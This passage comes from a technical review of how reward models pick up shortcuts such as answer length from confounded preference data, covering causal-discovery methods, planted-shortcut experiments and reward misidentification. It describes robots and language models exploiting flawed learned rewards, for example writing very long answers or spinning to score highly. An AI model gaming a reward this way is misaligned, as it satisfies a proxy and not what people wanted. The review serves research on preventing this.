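Training speed might also indicate causal direction, without an explicit code, if networks learn faster when predicting effect from cause. Tamim (2026) claims that they do in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*. The method rescales both variables to a variance of one, then trains one network to predict *Y* from *X* and another to predict *X* from *Y*. The network whose error on held-out data falls below a threshold in fewer steps is taken to be the one predicting effect from cause.

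Tamim reports 96% accuracy on 108 Tübingen pairs, where always giving the more common answer would be right 72.2% of the time. In simulations, the method was right in all 30 runs for a sine curve, all 30 for an exponential and 26 of 30 for a cubic. Without the rescaling, it was right in only 6 of the 30 cubic runs. It could not find the direction of a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, where theory predicts that the two directions tie.

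The argument for the method has a serious gap. Tamim offers a theorem for the case where *Y* is a nonlinear, one-to-one function of *X* plus independent noise. The proof relies on the claim that the backward network has a larger unavoidable error, but it doesn't derive this claim, which can be false. Let *X* be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let *Y* = *X* + 0.3*X*³ plus a little noise. If *f* is the function, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the noise is small, the smallest possible errors after rescaling are about

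$$\text{forward: } \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}, \qquad \text{backward: } \frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[1/f'(X)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here the backward error is about 7% smaller than the forward error. The theorem also requires every value of *X* to be possible, but adding very thin tails to the distribution would barely change this result.

The reported results are also inconsistent. Tamim predicts that the method will fail for *Y* = *X*², because *X* and −*X* give the same *Y*. One table lists all 30 runs on this curve as correct, but notes that they are right for the wrong reasons, while another lists all ten runs as wrong. Tamim's explanation is that the backward network quickly learns to predict zero every time. But always predicting zero would give an error of one on rescaled data, far above the threshold of 0.05 in the main experiments, so the network should never have finished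 training. Most Tübingen pairs also had scores near zero, so the 96% depends largely on small differences in training time. These problems make the result weak evidence that training speed reveals causes.

### Allowing for a hidden common cause

Some Tübingen pairs may have no correct direction. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019), in *We Are Not Your Real Parents*, reviewed 100 of them and judged 41 to be mainly causal and six to be mainly the result of a common cause. For example, they thought shared market influences probably explained three pairs of stock returns. They considered the other 53 unclear, including the abalone's age and length, since the same developmental process may drive both.

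Their method, CoCa, compares two explanations of a set of features *X* and an outcome *Y*. In the causal explanation, the features vary independently and *Y* is a weighted sum of them plus noise. In the confounded explanation, a hidden variable *Z* influences every feature as well as *Y*, and nothing else connects them. We cannot simply pick the values of *Z* that fit best, because *Z* could copy *X* and would then always explain the data at least as well. CoCa instead averages over the possible weights, *w* or *W*, and over the possible values of *Z*:

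$$L_{\text{causal}} = -\log\Big(P(X)\int P(Y\mid X,w)\,P(w)\,dw\Big),$$

$$L_{\text{confounded}} = -\log\iint P(X,Y\mid Z,W)\,P(Z)\,P(W)\,dZ\,dW.$$

If *Z* has many possible values, one that happens to fit well contributes little to the average. CoCa chooses the explanation with the shorter code.

With only one feature, CoCa has little evidence to distinguish the two explanations, because both produce a pair of correlated Gaussian variables. With several features, a hidden cause also makes the features correlate with one another, which the causal explanation doesn't predict. In simulations with a three-dimensional *Z*, CoCa was accurate over all its decisions when there were six or nine features. With a single feature, it did significantly better than chance only when it skipped the quarter of cases where it was least confident.

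Relying on correlations between features would be a problem for preference data, because answers with headings also tend to have lists, regardless of what raters think of either. CoCa's causal explanation would describe such features poorly even if both directly influenced approval, so CoCa might report a hidden common cause of the features and approval where none exists.

On the 47 pairs that Kaltenpoth and Vreeken had classified, CoCa tended to call pairs causal, including pairs they had judged to be confounded. When it had to decide every case, its accuracy fell to about 87%, which is what calling every pair causal would have achieved. Its confidence was higher, though, for the pairs they had judged causal. Only six pairs were labelled confounded, which is too few to measure how well CoCa detects confounding, and the researchers who built the method had assigned those labels by judgement.

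An optical experiment provides a better test because the experimenters controlled the hidden cause. The features were the nine pixels of an image on a laptop screen, and the outcome was the brightness at a nearby sensor. The hidden cause was a set of randomly flickering lights that could affect both the camera and the sensor. CoCa gave correct answers with high confidence when the relationship was almost purely causal or almost purely confounded, and its confidence was low in between.

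Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026), in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders*, allow curved relationships and consider four possibilities for variables *A* and *B*: *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *A*, a hidden variable causes both, or they are unrelated. LNML stands for luckiness normalized maximum likelihood, a code that includes a penalty for complicated curves. Since the hidden variable is unobserved, they let *A* and *B* stand in for it and approximate the confounded total as

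$$L(A\mid B) + L(B\mid A).$$

This isn't a usable code, because a receiver would need *B* to decode *A* and *A* to decode *B*. It is also shorter than both directed totals whenever each variable helps predict the other, even if there is no hidden cause. Que and colleagues therefore classify pairs by comparing the two directed totals instead, and flag a pair as possibly confounded if the totals differ by less than a fixed amount per observation.

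In simulations with curved relationships and some observed causes, choosing the shortest of the four totals was right for 40% to 65% of datasets, and the gap rule was right for 75% to 100%. Que and colleagues motivate the rule with a theorem about two variables whose only cause is a hidden variable they share. The theorem assumes that the hidden variable's effects are smooth and locally invertible, and that the regressions meet a technical condition. The gap then grows at most in proportion to the sample size, and this upper limit is lower when the two effects are more alike. But the theorem doesn't show that causal pairs have larger gaps, and Que and colleagues call their rule heuristic.

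When Que and colleagues simulated pairs of variables with no observed causes, the gap separated causal from confounded pairs almost perfectly for cubic curves, with an AUROC of 94% to 100%, but the AUROC for linear relationships was only 27% to 66%. The method also performed poorly on networks of five observed variables, where it found the confounded pair in only 35% to 50% of cases. In one set of these experiments, 68% to 85% of the pairs it flagged were false alarms.

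### Learners that do not compare causal models

All these methods choose between causal models by comparing their scores. A reward model makes no such comparison because it only has to predict verdicts from answers. Even perfect results on these benchmarks would therefore not show that a reward model tends to rely on correctness rather than length.

The closest thing here to reward modelling is how Origo builds its trees for *Y*. If the columns of *X* recorded the properties of answers and *Y* recorded the verdicts, the trees would predict verdicts from properties, as a reward model does. But the benchmarks scored only the inferred causal direction between *X* and *Y*, so they don't show whether the trees used the causal columns of *X*.

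SLOPE and CISC were much more accurate when they left close cases undecided, but reward models also have no equivalent of this. Training produces one set of scores and no measure of how close a different rule came. Developers could measure this by training separate reward models on different features and comparing their total description lengths. Even a large gap would not guarantee that the model with the shorter description used causal features, since RDMDL and SLOPE systematically chose the wrong direction on MN-U.

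The difference is even greater for confounding. CoCa can detect a hidden common cause only because one of the two explanations it compares includes such a cause. A standard reward model has no such explanation to compare, so it would use a confounded feature like any other feature that helps predict votes.

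## Experiments on neural networks with planted shortcuts

In the example of length and correctness, the ideal compressor switched from one rule to the other once it had enough labels. Networks don't add up description lengths during training, so only experiments can show whether they switch too. Researchers test this by planting a shortcut in the training data and measuring which feature the network uses.

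### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues trained networks on their digit benchmark to decide whether a digit is at least five, so the digit's shape is the causal feature. They sometimes flipped the label, then coloured the digit according to the resulting label and which of two environments the image belongs to. In the first environment, digits labelled "small" are green and those labelled "large" are red. In the second, the colours are reversed. They also added a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of *K* random patterns from which the watermark is drawn.

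Colour alone predicts the label only if one environment is more common than the other. The watermark predicts nothing by itself, but it identifies the environment, which determines which label each colour indicates. Together, the watermark and the colour determine every label, including the flipped ones. A network has to memorise 2*K* patterns to use this shortcut, so changing *K* changes the shortcut's complexity.

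The main experiments used two versions of the task. The first had no watermarks or flipped labels, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour therefore predicted 75% of the labels and the digit predicted all of them, so a network should use colour when it has few images and the digit when it has many. In the second version, the environments were equally common, 15% of the labels were flipped and *K* was 50. The digit therefore predicted 85% of the labels, while the watermark and colour together predicted all of them. A network should use the digit until it has enough images to make memorising a hundred patterns worthwhile.

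### Measuring the cost of a feature

To predict when a network will switch, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each feature. They made separate datasets in which they shuffled everything except one feature, so a network could learn only that feature. They then used prequential coding to count the extra bits that each feature took while a network was learning it:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

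Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the first *i* − 1 labels and $p_N$ is the final network. Retraining after every label would take too long, so they retrained from random weights at exponentially spaced dataset sizes and used each network to encode the next block of labels. The table shows the calculation with invented figures for a feature whose final network needs 0.2 bits per label.

| Labels in the block | Network used | Bits per label | Extra bits in the block |
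|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | untrained | 1.00 | 80 |
| 101–200 | trained on 100 labels | 0.70 | 50 |
| 201–400 | trained on 200 labels | 0.40 | 40 |
| 401–800 | trained on 400 labels | 0.25 | 20 |

The feature's description length is the sum of the last column, 190 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed that prequential coding gives much shorter codes for deep networks than variational inference, the traditional method, even though variational inference explicitly minimises code length.

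Marty and colleagues also included partly trained networks as candidates, such as one that recognises only rough shapes. They predict a switch at the dataset size where a candidate that uses a different feature becomes the one with the shortest total description.

These predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network they are meant to explain. The experiment therefore tests whether the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when both are present. It does not test whether networks tend to use features with short programs in some language independent of the network.

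*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model to learn from examples in its input, by predicting each next item, directly minimises a prequential code. Such training reduces both the model's errors and the complexity of the rule it infers from those examples. This result does not cover standard reward models, which learn by changing their weights to fit a fixed set of comparisons.

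### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues then trained networks on the original images, with all the features present, at many dataset sizes. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and used a small amount of weight decay. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling one feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

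The predicted and observed switches coincided in both versions of the task. In the second version, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks. Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and different watermark banks, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They also report that the points lie close to the line where the two are equal, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

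Noisier colours made the networks switch to the digit sooner, and noisier digits made them switch to the watermarks sooner. Larger watermark banks should delay the switch to the watermarks, because they make the shortcut's description longer. Marty and colleagues write in their main text that larger banks do delay the switch, but in a figure caption they write that it comes earlier. The caption is probably a mistake, since the reason it gives is the longer description, which should cause a delay.

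The ideal compressor drops colour completely at the switch because the candidates use separate features, but the real networks kept using colour to some extent. If a reward model similarly kept even a small weight on length, a language model tuned on its score could exploit that weight by writing very long answers.

### Ignoring a more reliable feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had earlier found a much stronger preference for simple features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because low values belong to one class and high values to the other. A "7-slab" feature needs six, because the classes alternate along it in seven bands.

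When one linear feature and many slab features all predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the linear one. Shuffling the slab features left the networks' predictions unchanged, even when there were 249 such features. Given images that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks likewise used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. An ideal compressor would do the same, as in the earlier case where length and correctness always agreed.

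The next experiment is harder to explain. The linear feature now predicted only 95% of the labels, while each slab feature still predicted all of them. The networks continued to use only the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100%. Changing the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

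Even this result may be compatible with ideal compression. The linear feature gave no information about 10% of the examples, so a code that uses it needs about 0.1 bits per label, and the slabs could save at most that much. Suppose a network trained on the slabs alone guesses until it has seen *n* examples and then learns the slab rule. The rule's description length is then about *n* bits, so using it shortens the total description only if there are more than about 10*n* examples. Between *n* and 10*n* examples, an ideal compressor would therefore ignore the slabs, even though they are the better feature and a network could learn them in isolation.

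The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they must still have memorised many of the ambiguous examples, which the linear feature could not classify. This was wasteful because it did not improve their accuracy on new data.

A reward model that uses a feature poorly may still have been able to learn it. For example, a model might be able to learn correctness from its training pairs if length were uninformative, yet rely on length when both are available.

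### Which feature a network learns first

One reason that networks rely on shortcuts is that they often learn them earlier in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for this. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and causal features, and let α be the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature indicates the correct label. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

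$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

The factor 2α − 1 is the fraction of examples that support the shortcut minus the fraction that contradict it. Suppose raters always choose the more correct answer, which is also the longer one in 87.5% of pairs. The factor is then 0.75, so a network would learn length first if the length feature were more than a third stronger than the correctness feature.

Fazla and Hashemi proved that, when the condition holds, the network initially does worse than guessing on examples that contradict the shortcut. The proof covers only the early training of an idealised, very wide network, so it does not show which features the finished network uses. It also does not define the two strengths, which makes the condition hard to check before training. Their experiment with photographs of land birds and water birds shows the same pattern in a standard image network, whose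 response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

This theorem measures how easy a feature is to learn by the number of training steps it takes, while prequential coding uses the number of examples. The two measures often agree, but a network that trains for long enough can stop relying on a feature it learned first. The theorem therefore explains how a network learns a shortcut first, but doesn't show that the network will keep relying on it.

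### The effect of the optimiser

The order of learning also depends on the *optimiser*, the rule for adjusting the weights in response to errors. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method, with Muon, a newer and faster method that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. SGD changes the weights most in the directions that currently reduce the error most. Muon rescales each update to be about the same size in every direction.

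The difference is easiest to see in a network without nonlinearities. If a pattern in the data has strength *s*, and σ is how much of it the network has learned, an idealised version of gradient descent gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma).$$

When σ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *s*, so a pattern four times as strong takes about a quarter of the time to learn. If the network starts with very small weights, it learns the strong pattern almost completely before the weak one has grown noticeably. A simplified version of Muon instead learns both patterns at the same rate and finishes the weaker one first because there is less of it to learn.

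Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with images of digits that each contained one extra pixel, whose position revealed the digit, so the shape and the pixel each predicted every label. They recorded the highest accuracy that each network reached during training on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon because it learned the digit's shape first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. Simplicity bias therefore helped when the causal feature (the shape) was stronger than the shortcut (the pixel), and hurt when it was weaker.

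Peak accuracy overstates how well both methods work, because choosing when to stop requires test images without the shortcut. For a reward model, the equivalent would be pairs in which the shorter response is the correct one.

The experiment also shows that SGD's bias is not a preference for short programs. A rule that reads the position of one pixel is short whether the pixel is bright or faint, while recognising handwriting takes a much longer program. A learner that minimised program length would therefore use the pixel at every brightness, but whether SGD used it depended on how bright it was. Prequential coding might account for this, because a network probably needs more examples to learn to use a faint pixel, but Dragutinović and colleagues did not measure description lengths.

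In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, learning features one at a time helped a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, find a shared rule. They trained the model to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The version trained with SGD did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, while the version trained with Muon did poorly. Results about simplicity bias under one optimiser may therefore not apply to a reward model trained with another.

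### Pruned and distilled models

Engineers also use "compression" to mean making a trained network smaller. *Pruning* removes some of its weights, and *distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate it. Both differ from a preference for simple functions during training.

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) tested pruned and distilled versions of BERT, an early pretrained language model, on data that differed from their training data. The compressed models generalised poorly, and the paper relates this to language models' reliance on shortcuts such as overlapping words. It notes that developers mostly evaluate compressed models on data similar to the training data, which would hide the problem.

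These results give no reason to expect a smaller reward model to rely more on causal features. Pruning and distillation are usually designed to preserve a model's behaviour on ordinary examples. If the longer response is also the correct one in most pairs, a compressed reward model can lose much of its sensitivity to correctness and still give nearly the same scores on those pairs. The loss would affect mainly the rare pairs where the shorter response is correct.

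### What pretraining changes

Most of these networks started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier study of image networks in which, when two features predicted the label equally well, the network usually favoured the one that was easier to read from its activations before training. Pretraining changes which features are easy to read before reward training begins, and therefore which are easy to learn.

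In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether description length still predicts feature use after pretraining. They wanted to explain why a fine-tuned BERT model failed to use relevant information it had. The model judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the sentences contain the same words, yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

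Lovering and colleagues used prequential coding to measure how easily a model learns to detect each feature. They also varied the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the causal one, which contradict the shortcut. They started with a small untrained network and sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the causal feature was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the causal feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network still failed even when a far larger share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

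They then fine-tuned several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The shortcuts included sentence length and the presence of particular words. Across 20 datasets, when the causal feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, the models needed less evidence to use the causal feature. This is the best evidence that the description-length account also applies to pretrained models, provided that researchers measure description length after pretraining.

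The same pattern appears when developers tune a language model on a reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the causal feature and negatively if it did not. In one task, the causal feature was a rating above six out of ten, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 got a high reward on prompts that contradicted the shortcut only once such prompts made up 5% of the training set. For an easier causal feature, 1% was enough, and for one that required counting spaces, the figure was 50%. The reward always depended on the causal feature, so a language model can learn a shortcut during tuning even if the reward does not depend on it.

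In both studies, the causal feature determined the correct response exactly, whereas preference labels are noisy. In the earlier example, where raters made mistakes in 10% of pairs, the correctness rule needed about 1,900 labels to replace the length rule. Without those mistakes, the correctness rule would save 0.544 bits per label instead of 0.253 and would need only about 880 labels. Experiments with perfect labels therefore probably underestimate how much preference data a reward model needs to stop using a shortcut.

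Pretraining can make a model either more or less likely to use a shortcut. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) presents theory and a toy experiment in which learning to fill in missing words made a model less dependent on individual words that happened to predict the label. *LEVI* (2024) describes the opposite risk, that a model can inherit a spurious feature from pretraining even if the fine-tuning data do not contain it. In a linear model, this happens because training updates never change the weight of a feature that is always zero during fine-tuning, so the feature keeps its pretrained weight. A reward model could therefore keep a preference from pretraining that its comparison data did not correct.

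To predict what a reward model will learn, we need to know which features modern language models learn most easily. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared 37 features in *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate two kinds of passage that differed in two features, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned to use. In this example, it sorted the passages by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

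The researchers gave each feature a single strength score. In 92.4% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which of the two features the model would learn. The strongest features included whether a passage was in Spanish or English. The weakest included whether a passage made false claims and sycophancy, defined here as going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it. The ranking was broadly similar in a model with 27 billion parameters. Results for reward models correlated with those for classifiers but were not identical.

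AI systems ran most of the post's experiments. Its writer thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The features in the passages were also perfectly matched, which is an extreme case. But if the ranking holds for preference data, factual accuracy remains harder to learn than obvious features of style, even after pretraining. A reward model would then need many comparisons in which the accurate answer lacks the style that usually accompanies it.

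## Confounded preference data: conditions and experiments

In most of the experiments with planted shortcuts, some training examples contradicted the shortcut, and a network trained on enough of them could learn the causal feature. Real preference data may contain very few such examples, or none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which votes are enough to show what causes approval, then weakened or broke some of those conditions and tested how reward models performed.

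### When votes reveal causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt and its two answers as a medical treatment and the rater's vote as the outcome. Let *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) be 1 if a rater would choose answer *y* over *y*′ for prompt *x*, and 0 otherwise. We want its average over all raters, but the data give only the average over raters who actually saw that pair. These averages are equal,

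$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid x,y,y'],$$

if three conditions hold. *Consistency* means that the recorded vote is the one the rater would give to that pair. The second condition is that there are no unobserved confounders, so the texts a rater sees have nothing to do with how that rater would vote on any particular pair. The raters who saw a pair are then typical of all raters. The third is overlap, which ensures that some raters did see it.

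Overlap cannot hold for whole texts, because a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts affect approval only through a limited set of features, and that this set leaves out nothing relevant. Overlap then only has to hold for combinations of features, and votes on old answers can predict votes on new answers that share their features. The set must include features of the prompt, because the same degree of conciseness can count for an answer when people ask for a summary and against it when they ask for a story.

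The reward model has to learn these features from the votes, and if it measures a causal feature badly, it can shift some of that feature's weight to a spurious one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation where a hidden variable, user engagement, increases both the quality of an answer's content and its length. Approval depends only on content, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of content and the exact length, and it learns to reward length.

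A small calculation shows why. Suppose content and length each equal engagement plus independent variation, every component has a variance of one, and approval is twice the content. If the model measures content exactly, the best linear prediction gives content a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0. If the measurement has an error with a variance of one, the best weights are 1.2 for content and 0.4 for length, because length now carries information about content that the noisy measure missed. More votes would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. The simulation's causal reward model gives length a weight of about zero by adjusting for length, which requires someone to know already that length is the feature to remove.

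### Why only differences are identifiable

When the conditions hold, we can work backwards from votes to scores. If *P* is the probability that raters choose *y* over *y*′, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Preference data give only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, since adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change any votes. Raters never compare a poem with an answer about tax law, so we can't tell from the data which is better.

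This ambiguity does no harm when developers tune a language model, because the model answers each prompt separately and an added constant raises the reward of every possible answer equally. The constant matters in other settings. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. If we add two points per step, the robot gains one point per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal. If people judge stretches of the robot's behavior by their total reward, their preferences between stretches of equal length would be the same under both rewards.

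The sizes of the differences are also recoverable only because raters are inconsistent. Knox and colleagues give the example of choosing between a certain zero and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A rater who compared single outcomes without mistakes would rank the prize first, zero second and the loss last in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons would not show whether to gamble.

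### Raters who choose their own questions

On many sites, the same person writes the prompt and votes on the responses, so expertise can become a confounder, as in the earlier example of medical experts who like jargon.

Suppose that experts choose the answer with more jargon 75% of the time and everyone else chooses it 25% of the time, whatever the topic. If experts write 80% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones, and each person votes on the answers to their own questions, the answer with more jargon gets 65% of the votes on niche questions and 30% on everyday ones. A reward model trained without information about who voted will learn that jargon improves answers to niche questions, although nobody's preference depends on the topic. An assistant trained with that reward model will then give a patient who asks about a rare disease an answer written for doctors.

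If the site instead assigned equal numbers of both kinds of question at random, experts would cast 45% of the votes on each kind, and jargon would win 47.5% of the time on both. Without random assignment, developers could analyse experts and non-experts separately, but only if they knew who the experts were and each group judged some answers of every kind.

Random assignment removes the confounding, but raters can still disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with unlimited votes on random pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants are well off. Most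 users would rather read about something other than a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less because the votes record how many users prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them.

A rater's circumstances could also act as hidden context. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls labeling conditions a "plausible and testable source of distortion". For example, if tired raters preferred short answers and the hardest prompts tended to come at the end of a shift, tiredness would be a confounder.

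### Two qualities that usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of limited overlap using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each answer has a score from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and another for following instructions. They generated each vote by picking the answer with the higher weighted total, with a weight of one quarter for truthfulness and three quarters for instruction-following. They then selected sets of 15,000 training pairs so that the two answers' difference in truthfulness had a chosen correlation with their difference in instruction-following. The reward model was a small network that took the fixed internal representations of Llama-3-8B, a language model, as input and was not given the scores.

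They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful but the other followed instructions better. The second column of the table gives the estimated share of such conflicts in training, based on their formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

| Training correlation | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
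|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely falls, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs would notice little. Conflicting pairs are probably harder even without a correlation, because each answer's advantage partly cancels the other's, and this would explain the gap of nearly five points at zero correlation. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is therefore a better measure of the correlation's effect. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the closest to ordinary use.

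Both qualities are causal in this experiment, so the reward model's mistake is in how it weights them. An answer that is better on both wins whatever the weights are, so the vote gives no evidence about them. Only conflicting pairs, where each answer is better on one quality, provide that evidence, and at a correlation of 0.9 there are only about 2,150 of them among the 15,000 pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider this a statistical problem, because some conflicting pairs remain and unlimited data would determine the weights.

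### Objectives tied to prompts

Their second experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with two parts. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless answer in the other. The prompts in the two parts were noticeably different, so the rater's objective always matched the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which reply to a harmful request someone would choose if they cared only about helpfulness.

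With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the rater's objective matched the prompt type 50% to 100% of the time. They compared three designs, all of which took this objective as an input.

The base model feeds the text and the objective into a single network. The multihead model summarises the text without using the objective and passes the summary to one of two smaller networks, each of which produces scores for one objective. The adversarial model adds another network that predicts the objective from the summary, and training alters the summary to make this prediction fail. Because objective and prompt type are correlated in the training data, this also tends to remove the prompt type from the summary. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, where raters with one objective judge answers to the type of prompt associated with the other.

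| Training pairs where objective matches prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say the multihead design makes the model more robust to confounding. But its lead over the base model shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.4 as the share of matched pairs rises from 50% to 90%, which suggests that the design improves the model in general rather than its robustness to confounding specifically. The evidence of robustness is stronger for the adversarial design, whose lead over the multihead model grows from 0.8 to 2.6 points over the same range.

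When every training pair is matched, all three models score below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model does slightly worse than the others. The training data contain no votes on harmful requests from anyone who cared only about helpfulness, and changing the network cannot add them. On matched cases, the adversarial model scores 68.4%, two points higher than when it is trained without confounding, so ordinary testing would have made the most confounded data look the best.

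These designs also depend on knowing each rater's objective, which real datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons, and collecting pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

### Accurate rewards and poor behaviour

Neither experiment tuned a system on the rewards it produced, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already done this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose tasks with a known true reward and recorded 324 attempts at each, with varying amounts of random error. They then used the true reward to label the better attempt in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, trained a robot to maximise the model's score, and compared that robot with one trained on the true reward.

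| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and the scratching robot flailed. In every task, the learned reward scored this behaviour higher than that of the robot trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that a reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour when optimised.

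The spinning came from a spurious feature. Faster joint movement correlated slightly with success in the recorded attempts, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight, and the robot then spun far faster than in any recording. The feeding error involved a causal feature. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further back brings it closer. The reward model learned to reward moving back instead of getting close, but moving back once the spoon is behind the mouth takes it further away. Identifying the causal features is therefore not enough if the data do not show how they affect success outside the usual range.

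More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, while success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. The largest dataset contains less evidence than its size suggests, because each attempt appears in 323 comparisons. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues collected 50 rounds of new comparisons of the robot's own attempts during training, but its performance remained poor.

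Another version of the feeding task hid the information about where the food was. The robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could see every causal feature. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

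### Asking raters for reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds some of the missing information by attaching a reason to each comparison. In the earlier example of robots that handle the larger of two cubes, the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. Adding reasons greatly improved accuracy when the colours were swapped. The method, ReCouPLe, works by restricting how the score can use a feature.

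Without reasons, the network turns a recorded attempt τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), and the score is the product φ(τ)·θ, where θ represents the description of the task. Since each task has its own θ, red can raise the score when the task is picking up a cube and lower it when the task is placing one. ReCouPLe uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into another list of numbers, ψ, and isolates the part of φ(τ) that points in the direction of ψ. This part contributes

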